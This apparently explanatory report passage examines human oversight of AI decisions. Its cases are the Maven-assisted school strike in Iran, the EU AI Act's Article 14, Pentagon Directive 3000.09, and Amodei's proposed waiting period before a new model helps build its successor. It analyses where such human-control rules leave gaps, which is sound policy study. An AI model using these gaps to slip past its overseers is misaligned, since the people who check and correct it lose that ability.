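The main dispute is how much the software contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. But the database error was human, and an officer using the same database without Maven might have chosen the same target. The newsletter's summary also lists cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians. The strike's legality is also disputed, since the UN mission found grounds to believe it was a war crime.

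The public does not know who approved the target of the Iran school strike, what Maven displayed or how long the review took. The Pentagon could resolve much of this by releasing the findings of its independent investigation. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the Pentagon opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

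Even if a person decided on the strike, it appears to fail the tracking condition. Its planners presumably had strong reason to avoid hitting a school, but the process did not respond to the fact that the building had become one. The strike may also fail the tracing condition, which requires someone who understood what Maven did not check.

Even with an hour to spare, a reviewer could have missed a note in an unconnected system, although a recent photograph would have shown the football pitch. If the officials' account is right, the strike is good evidence that giving a human the final decision is not a sufficient safeguard, but much weaker evidence that people would have planned the attack better without the software.

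### Rules that reserve decisions for people

#### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that help employers choose staff or banks assess borrowers. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

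These duties do not apply yet. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, recent amendments moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and lending. AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, has until August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. It also weakens a general duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it, but now only have to take measures that support such learning.

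Article 14 mainly protects a person's power to reject individual results. An employer could let software devise its whole recruitment strategy and still comply, as long as competent staff could overrule the software's assessment of a candidate. When software identifies someone at a distance by their face or other physical traits, the Act generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. This slows approval, but both people could still approve without looking closely. The Act would not have applied to Maven, because it excludes purely military systems.

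#### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must generally review a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action before formal development and again before forces receive it.

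This protects decisions close to the moment of attack and the decision to build such a weapon. "Appropriate" is flexible and does not always mean that a person approves each target. More importantly for Minab, the special review covers weapons that choose their own targets, so it seems to exclude a program that recommends targets to an officer, who then sends a missile. The directive is therefore strictest about the last step, although the failure at Minab began much earlier, with the intelligence about the site.

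#### Amodei's proposed wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for the most advanced AI companies. It would include a "speed limit" requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted 14. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) linked the gap to pressure from investors and rivals.

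If a company trained such a model every six months, 14 days would cover about 8 per cent of the time between models, and 60 to 90 days would cover a third to a half. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Anthropic's rule bars the new model from research meant to make future models more capable, but allows safety and security work. The distinction may be hard to apply, because a model that finds bugs for security reasons can also make research run more smoothly.

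The wait gives people time to study a new model before it influences its successor. Older models can still help plan research in the meantime, so the wait does not reserve that planning for people. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said the extra time helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding them.

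The proposal would also let the government or licensed outside testers block a company from releasing a model or even from training one. People outside the company could then veto a higher-level, strategic choice about whether to build a more powerful system. Amodei also wants companies to remain legally liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about liability but calls Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

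| Rule | Decision it protects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whether to accept, reverse or stop what a high-risk system does | Adopted, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | How to use force, and whether to build and field certain autonomous weapons | US military policy, in the version of January 2023 |
| Amodei's waiting period | When a new model may start helping to build its successor | Proposed for law; Anthropic follows a 14-day version voluntarily |
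| Amodei's outside veto | Whether a company may train or release a model | Proposed |

Under all of these rules, a machine could still draw up the plan. A rule to protect human planning might require the responsible person to write down the aim, the alternatives and the reasons for choosing one before anyone acts on the machine's proposal. A hospital could do this for a five-year plan, but an air force could hardly do it properly for 1,000 targets in a day unless it had prepared most of them in advance. The person could ask another program to write the reasons, so an inspector would have to question the person about them.
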